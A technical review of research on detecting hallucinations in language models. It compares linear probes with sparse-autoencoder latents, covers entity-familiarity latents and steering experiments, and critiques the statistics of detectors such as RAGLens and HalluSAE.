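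The regularization penalty may be the most useful detail for comparisons with SAEs. On chat versions of the models, strengthening it raised the linear probe's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957. The choice of layer matters about as much. On the base models, AUROC was 0.918 at the last layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.952 at the best layer. A new method can therefore easily appear to beat an untuned linear probe by a few points.

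The signal is also spread widely across the activation. A probe using 100 randomly chosen entries of the residual stream still reached 0.840, and a probe using 200 well-chosen entries reached 0.933.

### Why a near-perfect score can be an artefact

In most of these benchmarks, somebody produced the wrong answers on purpose. The right and wrong answers may therefore differ in style, and a probe can use this difference to separate them without any information about truth. A single yes/no cue, such as a hedging phrase, that occurs in 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones gives an AUROC of 0.90. A linear probe can also combine many weak cues using its thousands of weights. Thirty independent cues that follow bell curves, each with an AUROC of 0.64 alone, reach about 0.97 together. Other features of a dataset can also act as cues, as task type does in RAGTruth.

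Probes score 0.997 or more on HaluEval-QA, but they may be detecting surface differences in its hallucinated answers, which GPT-style models generated. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* also tests a much simpler detector, which measures how widely the answer's last token spreads its attention over the earlier text. In the model's first layer, this measure alone has an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941 on HaluEval-QA. The paper attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer has little information beyond the words themselves, so the result suggests that word overlap, length or phrasing is enough to identify many of the hallucinated answers. The paper finds no comparable signal on the benchmarks without a passage.

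O'Neill and colleagues' results fit the same suspicion. On the news articles, counting words and phrases that were absent from the source came within about 15 points of the probe. On ContraTales, where that count was useless (an F1 of 0.66), the probe's score fell by more than 20 points. Having one model write both the faithful and the hallucinated continuations removes authorship as a cue, but telling it to add an unsupported detail can leave other traces.

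Lee and colleagues argue that their mean shift is not an artefact, but some of their checks support this more strongly than others. Length alone gives an AUROC of at most 0.61, but length is only one possible cue. The probe scores at chance when they shuffle the labels, which rules out overfitting but not a real stylistic difference in the data. The result holds for all three models, but it would also hold if they all responded to the same telltale phrasing. The best evidence is an intervention on Qwen2.5-7B, where strengthening the direction made the model's multiple-choice answers on TruthfulQA less truthful and removing it made them more truthful. However, this test again uses TruthfulQA's supplied answers.

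They also ran a small pilot on the model's own answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the 817 TruthfulQA questions, getting 447 right and 370 wrong. A probe for this model had an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers, but when they applied the mean-shift direction from the supplied answers to the model's own, the AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. That direction was almost at right angles to the mean-shift direction from the model's own answers. The pilot tested only transfer, so a probe trained on the model's own answers might still work.

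False statements given to a model may be easier to detect than the model's own mistakes, even when the two match perfectly in style. A model that reads "The city of Baghdad is in China" usually has information that contradicts it. Its own mistakes are more often about things it has no good information on.

Azaria and Mitchell describe one exception. A model can't revise what it has already written. If it starts with "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of", it can no longer finish correctly, because Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is a kingdom. It might write "Niger" even though its activations contain enough information to identify the error. But if it writes "Tiztoutine has a population of" and was never trained on the figure, any number it gives is a guess. A detector can then only pick up signs of guessing, which may also be present when the number is right.

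### The model's own answers

Obeso and colleagues provide the most thorough test on text that models wrote themselves. They asked models for long, detailed answers on topics such as biographies and court cases, and marked unsupported details with their web-search procedure. Right and wrong details appear in the same response, so a probe can't use differences in authorship or instructions to tell them apart.

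Their linear probe scores every token and rates each name or date by its highest-scoring token. Labels can cover more than the mistake. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" may be wrong. The training loss therefore covers every token at first, then gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each labelled stretch. They also trained a stronger version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's own weights. The adapters improve detection but, unlike a linear probe, can change what the model writes.

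The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The first column shows the best of three scores that need no training: perplexity and entropy, which measure the model's uncertainty about each token, and semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

| Test set | Best uncertainty score | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
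| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The HealthBench and MATH results are encouraging because the probes' training data contained no medical or mathematical test material of this kind. The MATH result may partly reflect solution length, though, because each solution's score is its highest token score. Longer solutions get higher maximums by chance and may also be wrong more often. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe lost its advantage on short answers, scoring 0.92 on TriviaQA against 0.94 for token entropy. It kept a clear lead on long answers, with 0.85 against 0.76.

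A probe with an AUROC of 0.87 still misses many errors. On LongFact, the linear probe for the 70B model caught 65% of the unsupported details at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. Noisy labels probably lower this figure somewhat. The labels also omit some errors, because a false claim that links two real people may contain no invented name to mark.

The LoRA probes worked nearly as well on other models' answers, with AUROCs typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own. So the probes don't seem to depend much on the internal state of the model that wrote the text, such as its uncertainty while choosing a word. This test may differ from the benchmarks with supplied answers more in where the errors came from than in which model reads them, since the errors here were mistakes the models made without being asked to. The probes could still be relying partly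 on cues in the text. For instance, if models invent citations more often than city names, a probe could detect some errors better just by recognising citations.

The case for purely linear probes is also weakest for long answers. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report that small neural networks clearly beat linear probes at flagging individual tokens in free text. Their training objective has several parts, including a penalty for flagging too many tokens, which may account for some of the gain. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results to the difference between scoring whole supplied answers and scoring tokens in free text. If they are right, the finding that a linear probe is enough may not carry over to free text, where detectors would be most useful.

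Obeso and colleagues also tried using a detector to prevent wrong answers, by having the system stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Without the detector, Llama-3.3-70B attempts about 80% of the questions and gets fewer than 30% of those right. With it, the remaining answers were more accurate, but even with the stronger LoRA probes, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

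## Can a single SAE latent show that a model does not know something?

A single SAE latent can show fairly well whether a model recognises a name. The two best-studied latents, one for known entities and one for unknown ones, have AUROCs of about 0.87 and 0.75 on names not used to select them. But a model can recognise a name and still answer wrongly, and single latents are weaker evidence of such errors.

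### Finding a latent for unknown entities

Most of the evidence comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had Gemma 2 models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and checked the completions against the database. For films they tested the director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast, and for players the birthplace, birth date and teams. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got none.

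The labels are somewhat noisy because a model can guess a song's genre without knowing the song. Leaving out entities with exactly one correct attribute reduces the noise but also makes the task easier than real use, where a detector must score borderline cases too.

They then ran an SAE on the last token of each name, at every layer, and recorded how often each latent fired. A latent's separation score for unknown entities is

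s = (share of unknown entities on which it fires) − (share of known entities on which it fires)

The score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. If a detector uses only whether the latent fired, its AUROC is (1 + s)/2, where s is the score, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75.

A latent might score high on one type of entity because of something specific to that type, such as foreign-sounding surnames among the players. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types and picked the top one. If latent A scored 0.80 on players but 0.05 on songs, and latent B scored 0.50 and 0.45, they would pick B. They also excluded latents that fire on more than 2% of random tokens, because these are not specific to names.

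The best latents were in the middle of the network. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, separation scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. Latents in early layers tended to work for only some of the four types, and those that worked for all four were concentrated in the middle layers. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern with a different family of SAEs.

### What the two latents respond to

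The unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", none of which exist. The known-entity latent fires on the real versions. Both also respond to types of entity that were not used to select them, such as companies and museums.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows how often each latent fired.

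| Latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| For known entities | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| For unknown entities | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference was in the right direction for all three models, but the unknown-entity latent in the Gemma models missed nearly half of the songs. Some of these misses may be reasonable, because a new song can share its title with an old one.

The latents might also be responding to improbable text rather than to missing knowledge, since the tokens of a famous name are easier to predict than those of an obscure one. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation between a latent's activation and the probability the model had given to the token. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two Gemma 2 2B latents fire on only about 0.5% of tokens, which keeps the correlation small even if the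 effect is large. If the tokens on which a latent fires were a full standard deviation less probable than the rest, the correlation would still be only about −0.07. Ferrando and colleagues did find that the unknown-entity latents tend to fire on less probable tokens, though the effect was modest.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the two Gemma 2 2B latents as detectors on 800 held-out entities, using the chat version of the model. The AUROC was 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent. An inactive known-entity latent is therefore a better sign that the model lacks knowledge than an active unknown-entity latent.

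### An unfamiliar name and a wrong answer

A detector of unfamiliar names can score well as a detector of wrong answers, even if it can't detect errors about familiar entities. Suppose a test has 100 questions about familiar entities, of which the model gets 30 wrong, and 100 about unfamiliar ones, of which it gets 95 wrong. A detector that recognises unfamiliar names perfectly, and nothing else, flags 95 of the 125 wrong answers and 5 of the 75 right ones. Its AUROC for wrong answers is about 0.85. Its AUROC on the familiar entities alone is 0.5, and it misses all 30 errors. These errors may matter most, because people ask more often about famous things than about obscure ones.

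*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and correctness on the same entities in four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Each prompt asked who a person was, using the names of 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in every model. It separated famous from obscure real names just as well, so the result doesn't depend on invented names looking odd.

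The models' answers about the famous athletes were much worse than these scores might suggest. Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete and had Claude grade them. Under a strict standard, the smallest model got all five answers right for none of the 42 athletes, and the three larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19. Some of the failures were answers cut off by a length limit, but under a more lenient standard the counts were still only 6, 16, 24 and 33. A familiarity detector would have passed all of these wrong answers. The small models often identified the person correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world championship title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

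Detecting the errors about famous athletes was harder. The probe for the largest model had an AUROC of 0.93 at the lenient standard, but only 9 of the 42 athletes were in the error group. The probe for the smallest model had an AUROC of 0.58 on the most evenly split set of labels.

Scores like these should also be compared with a baseline above 0.5, because each is the best score from dozens of layers. To measure how much this selection raises the score, Brzezinka shuffled the famous and invented labels, leaving nothing to detect, and repeated the search. The best layer then scored about 0.65 on average, and above 0.72 to 0.74 in one run out of twenty. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem when selecting latents by testing the best one on new examples.

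Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that predict wrong answers directly. They used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model with 18 layers, and an SAE at layer 13. They left out questions that the model refused to answer and measured the latents' activations at the last token before its response. They ranked the latents by a t-statistic, which is the difference between a latent's average activation on right and wrong answers divided by the standard error of that difference. Unlike the separation score, this statistic accounts for how strongly a latent fires. As before, a latent had to predict wrong answers for every type of entity, except players, because the model refused nearly all questions about them.

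The winning latent had an AUROC of 0.73 on test questions. Its F1 was 0.72, which is unimpressive if at least half of the answers were wrong, since flagging every answer would score 0.67 or more. In ordinary text it fires on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it appears to respond to the idea that something is unknown or undisclosed. It is measured before the model answers, so it can only reflect the chance of an error. Many of the errors were presumably about entities the model didn't know, so unfamiliarity may again account for some of the 0.73. Ferrando and colleagues didn't fit a linear probe to the same answers, so this result can't show whether the latent is better or worse than a probe.

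### A larger model, with linear probes for comparison

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino (2026) repeated the search for an entity-recognition latent on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and compared the result with linear probes. The task was again to separate known from unknown entities across entity types.

| Detector | Layer | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
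| Best single latent | 31 | 0.814 | 0.731–0.898 |
| Logistic regression | 32 | 0.887 | 0.823–0.941 |
| Difference of means | – | 0.859 | – |

The signal was strongest in the middle layers, as in Gemma. This makes it less likely that the original finding depended on one small model or one set of SAEs. One latent out of about 65,000 also achieves most of the performance of a probe that uses the whole activation, which is striking for a dictionary learned without labels.

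Vicentino concludes that the latent and the logistic regression probe are statistically indistinguishable, and that the latent's advantage is that people can interpret it. The two intervals overlap between 0.823 and 0.898, so both detectors could have the same true AUROC, but the overlap does not establish that they are statistically indistinguishable. Each interval describes the uncertainty in one detector's score, while the comparison depends on the uncertainty in the difference between the scores, which can be much smaller.

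The published numbers allow a rough calculation. The widths of the intervals imply standard errors of about 0.043 for the latent and 0.030 for the probe, and the difference between the two AUROCs is 0.073. If two detectors run on the same examples and their errors have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(0.043² + 0.030² − 2r × 0.043 × 0.030)

If the two scores came from separate sets of entities, their correlation r would be 0 and the standard error of the difference about 0.052. The 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.03 to 0.18, which includes zero. If both scores came from the same entities, r would probably be well above zero, because a sample with many easy names raises both. With an r of 0.7, the standard error would fall to 0.031, the interval would run from 0.01 to 0.13, and the probe would be significantly better. The difference becomes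 significant at an r of roughly 0.5, so the separate intervals for the two scores are not enough to determine whether the probe is significantly better.

A paired bootstrap can settle whether the linear probe is better. Researchers draw a new sample of entities from the test set, with repeats allowed, compute both AUROCs on that sample, and record the difference. They repeat this thousands of times and check whether the middle 95% of the differences includes zero. Without such a test, the best estimate is that the linear probe's AUROC is about 0.07 higher, but there is a real possibility that the two are equal.

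### Does changing the latent change what the model does?

If a latent represents "I don't know this", increasing it might make a model decline to answer instead of inventing something. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction d to the residual stream:

x_new = x + αd

They did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens between the question and the answer, with α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector.

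Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, up from only some without steering. It even made the model decline to give LeBron James's birthplace. Steering with the known-entity latent slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented a birth date, August 1, 1994, for a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The SAEs came from the base model, which had not been trained to refuse questions, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training used an existing mechanism. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity latent didn't reduce refusals.

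They also traced part of how the steering works. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, extract facts about an entity from the last token of its name, and they attend more to the names of known entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced this attention. The reduction was significantly larger than with a random latent in 9 out of 10 comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all 10 for Llama, but only 1 for Gemma 2 9B.

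Such large changes may produce effects that the latent never has in normal use. One of Ferrando and colleagues' examples hints at this. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B invented an answer when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. It declined to answer at an α of 200, called Barnhorst a professional soccer player at 500, and began its response with a meaningless fragment at 1,200.

Che and Li tested the same unknown-entity latent at normal values. They first reproduced the steering result on 400 questions about unknown entities, raising the share of responses that gave no answer from 33% to 79%. Steering raised the latent's pre-threshold value to about 118, compared with a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7 on unedited questions.

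When the latent was set to 15.5, a high but natural value, at the last token of the name on 400 other questions, the share of responses without an answer went from 37.0% to 38.5%. The 95% interval for the change (−1.2 to 4.2 points) includes zero. Setting the latent to 118 at only that token raised the share to 49%. The rest of the steering effect probably comes from also editing the later tokens.

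A second test used entities with both a common and a rare name, such as the game "Battlefield Play4Free", also called "BFP4F". The model was 11 percentage points more accurate when the question used the common name. Copying the whole residual-stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, while copying only the value of the known-entity latent recovered none. The residual stream at that token therefore carries what the model needs to answer, but this latent alone does not.

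When Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model uses this direction. This doesn't contradict Che and Li's tests, which changed one token at one layer and could miss a signal that the model also carries elsewhere. Che and Li found that removing a general refusal direction at one place lowered refusals by 6 points or less, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45.

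A signal can be easy to detect and have little effect on behaviour. Suppose two entries of the residual stream, x₁ and x₂, are both 1 for unfamiliar names and 0 for familiar ones, and the later layers use only x₂ to decide whether to refuse. A detector that uses x₁ would identify unfamiliar names perfectly, but changing x₁ would not affect refusals. The Polish models may be a real example. Brzezinka's probe could identify unfamiliar athletes almost perfectly, yet the models declined or hedged at most three times in 1,680 answers about obscure or invented athletes.

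Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar split between detection and control in directions that don't come from an SAE. One direction separated invented from real entities perfectly (an AUROC of 1.000), but steering along it made fabrication worse. Another direction produced refusals but was a weak detector, and it was almost at right angles to the first, with a cosine of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models. Turning the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals on one class of test questions from 13% to 60%.

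Other researchers have had more success with steering. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (*Where Confabulation Lives*, 2025) used sparse projections to find directions linked to invented facts about unknown entities. They report that steering along these directions changed the model's behaviour with little disruption.

Vicentino's experiments on Qwen3.6-27B show how such an effect can mislead. They aimed to improve refusal calibration, meaning that a model declines the questions it can't answer and answers the ones it can. Steering with a single latent had no effect on calibration. Ablating 200 latents (switching them off) had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than ablating 200 random ones, which could easily be mistaken for success. But when Claude graded the answers about known entities, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and right answers had fallen from 8% to 0%. The remaining responses,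 presumably refusals and other non-answers, had fallen from 30% to 23%, so the model was answering more often but getting none of the answers right.

The starting figures are also odd, because a model that gets 62% of answers wrong and 8% right hardly knows these entities in the ordinary sense. Either the questions were much harder than the ones used to define "known", or the grading was very strict. Since the model started with only 8% right, losing all its right answers was a drop of just 8 percentage points.

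## How accurate are detectors that combine many SAE latents?

The best detectors that combine hundreds of SAE latents have AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 on answers similar to their training data. They beat every rival their developers tested, but none of those rivals was a well-tuned linear probe on the same layers. Ablations of RAGLens, the best-documented of these detectors, suggest that much of its lead comes from how it combines tokens and fits the classifier, and less from the latents themselves.

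### RAGLens: a thousand latents for unfaithful answers

RAGLens (Xiong et al., ICLR 2026) flags answers that contradict or go beyond a supplied document. For Llama-2-7B, it uses a public SAE at layer 15 with 131,072 latents, of which 192 fire on each token. It takes each latent's maximum activation over the answer, keeps the 1,000 latents with the highest mutual information with the label, and fits an additive model to them. Because the ranking scores each latent separately, the 1,000 can include many that respond to much the same thing.

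The theorem behind the max pooling shows how much one latent can reveal about the label. Let π be the share of answers that contain a hallucination, T the number of tokens in an answer, and, as before, p₁ and p₀ the probabilities that the latent fires on any one token of a hallucinated or a faithful answer. Write Δp for the difference between these probabilities and p̄ for their average. If T × p̄ is much smaller than 1, the information that the latent's maximum z̄ gives about the label is approximately

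I(z̄; label) ≈ [π(1 − π) / (2 ln 2)] × T(Δp)² / p̄ bits

With 100 tokens, p₁ = 0.002, p₀ = 0.001 and equal numbers of both kinds of answer, one latent provides 0.012 bits of the 1 bit needed to determine the label. A single token would provide only a hundredth as much. One rarely firing latent is weak evidence, so a detector needs many of them.

The theorem is a good reason to use all the tokens, but not to prefer the maximum to the average. A latent's average activation is above zero exactly when its maximum is, and for latents that rarely fire, nearly all the information is in whether they fired at all, so the same formula holds for averaging.

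Xiong and colleagues tested RAGLens on RAGTruth and on Dolly, a smaller set of answers based on documents that people had checked for relevance. The table shows AUROCs for answers that the two Llama-2 models wrote themselves. ReDeEP is an earlier detector for the same task that also uses the model's internals, and ITI is based on linear probes.

| Test set and model | RAGLens | ReDeEP | ITI | SAPLMA |
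|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.841 | 0.746 | 0.671 | 0.711 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 0.876 | 0.795 | 0.549 | 0.650 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.803 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.653 | 0.709 |

The RAGTruth test uses 450 responses per model, so an AUROC of 0.84 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, and a lead of almost 0.10 over ReDeEP is very unlikely to be luck. The Dolly test appears to be smaller. Many of its reported accuracies are exact multiples of 1/99, which suggests about 100 responses and standard errors of nearly 0.04, so the lead of 0.015 with the 13B model is too small to tell us much.

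Xiong and colleagues split the Dolly responses in half, chose latents and fitted the classifier on one half, tested it on the other, and then swapped the halves. Each detector therefore had perhaps 50 answers for picking 1,000 latents and learning 1,000 curves. Such a small training set makes the result noisy, but it shouldn't inflate the score, because each detector is tested only on answers that weren't used to build it.

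Some of the rival methods' scores look unreliable. Four methods based on the model's uncertainty or on repeated sampling have the same results to four decimal places for the 7B and 13B models, although the two models wrote different answers. On RAGTruth with the 7B model, SAPLMA's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on faithful answers) is only 52% despite an AUROC of 0.711, which suggests a badly chosen threshold. Azaria and Mitchell designed SAPLMA for the last word of a short statement, but RAG answers are often several paragraphs long.

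Incomplete labels are a problem for every detector in the table. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that a second round of annotation on 408 RAGTruth test items raised the number of marked hallucinations from 86 to 865. Suppose 40 of 100 answers contain a hallucination but annotators catch only 20 of them, at random. A perfect detector ranks all 40 above the other 60, but the labels count the 20 missed answers as faithful. Each labelled hallucination outranks the 60 faithful answers and, on average, half of the 20 missed ones. The measured AUROC is therefore (60 + 10)/80, or 0.875, which is about what RAGLens gets.

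Incomplete labels can also raise a detector's score if it learns which errors annotators tend to notice. Dubanowska and colleagues attribute most of the performance of leading detectors to spurious correlations, so RAGLens could be better or worse than its score suggests.

### Where the gain comes from

Xiong and colleagues varied one part of RAGLens at a time. They used Llama-2-7B and trained and tested the detector separately on each of RAGTruth's three tasks. In the data-to-text task, a model describes a business from structured records such as opening hours.

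| Tokens | Latents | Classifier | Summaries | Question answering | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | Selected | Additive | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.830 |
| Max pooling | All | Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| Max pooling | Selected | Logistic regression | 0.766 | 0.847 | 0.801 |
| Max pooling | Selected | Additive | 0.819 | 0.884 | 0.845 |

Max pooling over all the tokens instead of using only the last one adds 0.05 on average, and replacing logistic regression with the additive model adds 0.04. Neither change requires an SAE, since a linear probe can also use all the tokens and an additive model can take any list of numbers as input. With logistic regression, the latents average about 0.80 whether the detector uses all of them or only the selected ones.

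The most informative ablation replaces the latents with the raw entries of the residual stream and leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged. When the detector keeps many dimensions, the two versions perform about equally well. Xiong and colleagues say this is expected, since the latents are computed from the raw activations. But it means the latents can't explain most of RAGLens's lead over older detectors, because the raw version would have much the same lead.

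Max pooling even puts the raw version at a disadvantage, because it keeps only the highest value of each entry and so discards strongly negative values, which may be just as informative. It also removes information about which values occurred on the same token. Suppose an error shows up as two entries that are both 1 on the same token. An answer with (1, 1) on one token and an answer with (1, 0) on one token and (0, 1) on another both give (1, 1) after pooling. A linear probe that scores each token before taking the maximum can tell them apart.

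As the number of dimensions shrinks, the raw version gets worse faster than the SAE version. The difference is largest on AggreFact, a collection of summaries with human labels for factual consistency, and TofuEval, which contains summaries of meetings. The SAE clearly helps here because a few latents capture the relevant information better than a few raw entries do, which makes a detector easier to inspect. But this isn't evidence that latents beat a linear probe. A linear probe needs only one direction, which it learns from the labels, so it isn't restricted to the model's existing axes as the small raw version is.

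A further ablation concerns the threshold that sets most latents to zero. Using Llama-3.2-1B, Xiong and colleagues compared detectors built on pre-activations with detectors built on the thresholded values. Balanced accuracy was higher with pre-activations on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Pre-activations | Thresholded latents |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| AggreFact | 73.1% | 69.4% |
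| TofuEval | 68.7% | 56.4% |

They found the same pattern with transcoders, a related kind of sparse dictionary that learns to predict a layer's output from its input.

The theorem behind RAGLens can't explain this result, because it assumes latents that are zero almost everywhere, and the version without zeros does better. In that version, the SAE only supplies about 131,000 directions, from which the detector picks the ones that correlate with the label. A useful control would be to give the detector the same number of random directions. If those worked nearly as well, what the SAE had learned about the model would contribute little to the detector's accuracy.

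### HalluSAE: latents that push towards the wrong word

Chen and colleagues built HalluSAE to detect factual errors in Gemma-2-9B's short answers. It feeds 100 latents from 13 of the model's 42 layers into a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.

Chen and colleagues choose the layers with a measure they call geometric potential energy, by analogy with physics. For each layer, they average the latents over all correct answers to get a centre μ. An answer's energy is its squared distance from that centre:

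E(x) = ‖f(x) − μ‖²

Chen and colleagues then subtract the average energy of the correct answers from that of the wrong ones. They use layers 23 to 35, a range that starts where this gap first grows for three layers in a row and ends where it peaks. The gap grows from 5,862 to 121,245 over that range, which they interpret as a phase transition into hallucination.

A little algebra suggests a less dramatic reading. The energy gap equals

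‖μ_wrong − μ‖² + (V_wrong − V_correct)

where μ_wrong is the average over the wrong answers and V is the total variance of each group. The first term is the squared length of the difference of means, and the second measures how much more the wrong answers vary. Neither term takes the overall size of the latents into account. If every latent in a layer were 4.5 times as large, the gap would be 20 times as large, but the two groups would be no easier to separate. Residual-stream vectors usually get longer in later layers, so at least part of the 21-fold increase could simply reflect this.

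Choosing a range of layers also adds little accuracy. Using latents from all 42 layers gives AUROCs of 0.91 on HaluEval and 0.79 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.93 and 0.80 for the chosen range. The energy plot includes 900 answers of each kind, which is the whole HaluEval sample, so the choice of layers apparently relied partly on the test answers. This probably has little effect on the score, because the choice is so coarse.

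Within these layers, HalluSAE keeps the latents whose decoder directions most strongly promote the wrong token over the correct one, or the reverse. The table compares HalluSAE with the two supervised baselines.

| Detector | Input | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 100 latents from layers 23–35 | 0.929 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope | Activations from six layers | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| SAPLMA | Activations from layer 35 | 0.791 | 0.643 |

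All three detectors were trained only on HaluEval, so the TriviaQA column shows out-of-distribution performance. Chen and colleagues argue that SAE latents are more robust to such a change than raw activations. Their results support this in the comparison with SAPLMA but not in the one with HaloScope, since HalluSAE's AUROC fell by 0.125 and HaloScope's by only 0.055. HalluSAE still scored 0.015 higher than HaloScope on TriviaQA. With 4,000 test answers, that difference is about one and a half standard errors if the errors in the two scores are independent, and somewhat more if they are correlated, as they probably are.

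The HaluEval test has only 360 answers, so HalluSAE's score has a standard error of about 0.014, but its lead of 0.085 over HaloScope is too large to be noise. It is unclear whether HaloScope and SAPLMA are strong enough baselines.

Chen and colleagues' version of HaloScope is a neural network with 21,504 inputs and about 11 million weights, trained on 1,260 examples, so it could easily overfit. Their version of SAPLMA is a linear probe, but it uses a single late layer, while HalluSAE uses 13 layers. They report no logistic regression on the raw activations of layers 23 to 35, so their results don't separate the benefit of the latents from that of the extra layers.

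A better linear probe might well close the gap. Lee and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.927 to 0.935 on HaluEval with SAPLMA and 0.960 to 0.963 with logistic regression, using one layer from each of three other models. The best layers were 12, 14 and 18, all much earlier than layer 35. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues used supplied answers, while Chen and colleagues appear to have labelled Gemma's own answers, which are usually harder to judge. But the difference of 0.14 between two versions of SAPLMA shows how much the set-up matters.

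HalluSAE's results are also inconsistent. As a control, Chen and colleagues replaced the chosen latents with random ones from the same layers. One table gives an AUROC of 0.76 on HaluEval for 100 random latents, while another gives 0.71 for 130, although more latents should, if anything, improve the score. HalluSAE's own TriviaQA score is 0.804 in the main results and 0.840 in an appendix, and the HaluEval test set has 360 answers in some places and 270 in another. These discrepancies don't reverse the ranking, but they make small differences hard to trust.

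HalluSAE ranks latents highly if they promote tokens that happen to be wrong answers in the training set, so the latents it selects may not work as well on new questions. One of the latents that Chen and colleagues highlight fires most strongly when the model wrongly gives the year as 1993, and another when it confuses pairs such as Tesla and Edison. A latent that promotes "1993" would cause false alarms on a set of questions where 1993 is often correct. This problem may partly explain the drop on TriviaQA.

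### Testing the same recipe on multiple-choice questions

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested an adapted version of HalluSAE on two smaller models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B. They turned eight datasets into multiple-choice questions and varied the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. As in the original HalluSAE, they picked 100 latents by how strongly each pushed the model toward the wrong or the correct answer, then fitted a logistic regression to them with an L1 penalty.

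The selected latents had a mean AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for 100 random latents that were active on the same questions. Careful selection therefore added only 0.014 in this test, whereas the original margin over random latents was at least 0.17 on HaluEval and 0.12 on TriviaQA. Lee and colleagues similarly found that 100 random entries of the residual stream are enough for an AUROC of 0.840. Both results suggest that the signal is spread widely.

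The retest differs from the original in two ways that could lower HalluSAE's performance. It uses two fixed layers per model instead of searching for a range of layers. Its answers are single letters, so a latent that pushes the model towards the wrong answer may just represent a letter, such as B.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues checked for this kind of shortcut by measuring how much each latent's activation depends on the letter of the correct option, the prompt template, the order of the options, and the topic or length of the text. A latent failed if it ranked in the top fifth of latents on any of these four measures. Of the 711 latents that the HalluSAE classifiers used, 95.5% failed in every setting where they were selected.

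That figure needs a baseline because the test is relative, so many latents have to fail it. If the four measures were independent, a latent would pass all of them with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, and 59% of latents would fail in any one setting. HalluSAE's latents still fail clearly more often than that. The median HalluSAE latent also fires on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.1% for the median random latent. A latent that fires on more than half of all prompts is unlikely to represent a specific kind of error.

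Changing these latents greatly changed the model's preferences but corrected almost none of its mistakes. Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured the margin between the scores of the correct option and the strongest wrong one. Editing a HalluSAE latent moved the margin by 1.76 on average, compared with 0.24 for a random latent. But editing a HalluSAE latent corrected only 0.33% of wrong answers, about the same as the 0.35% for a random latent.

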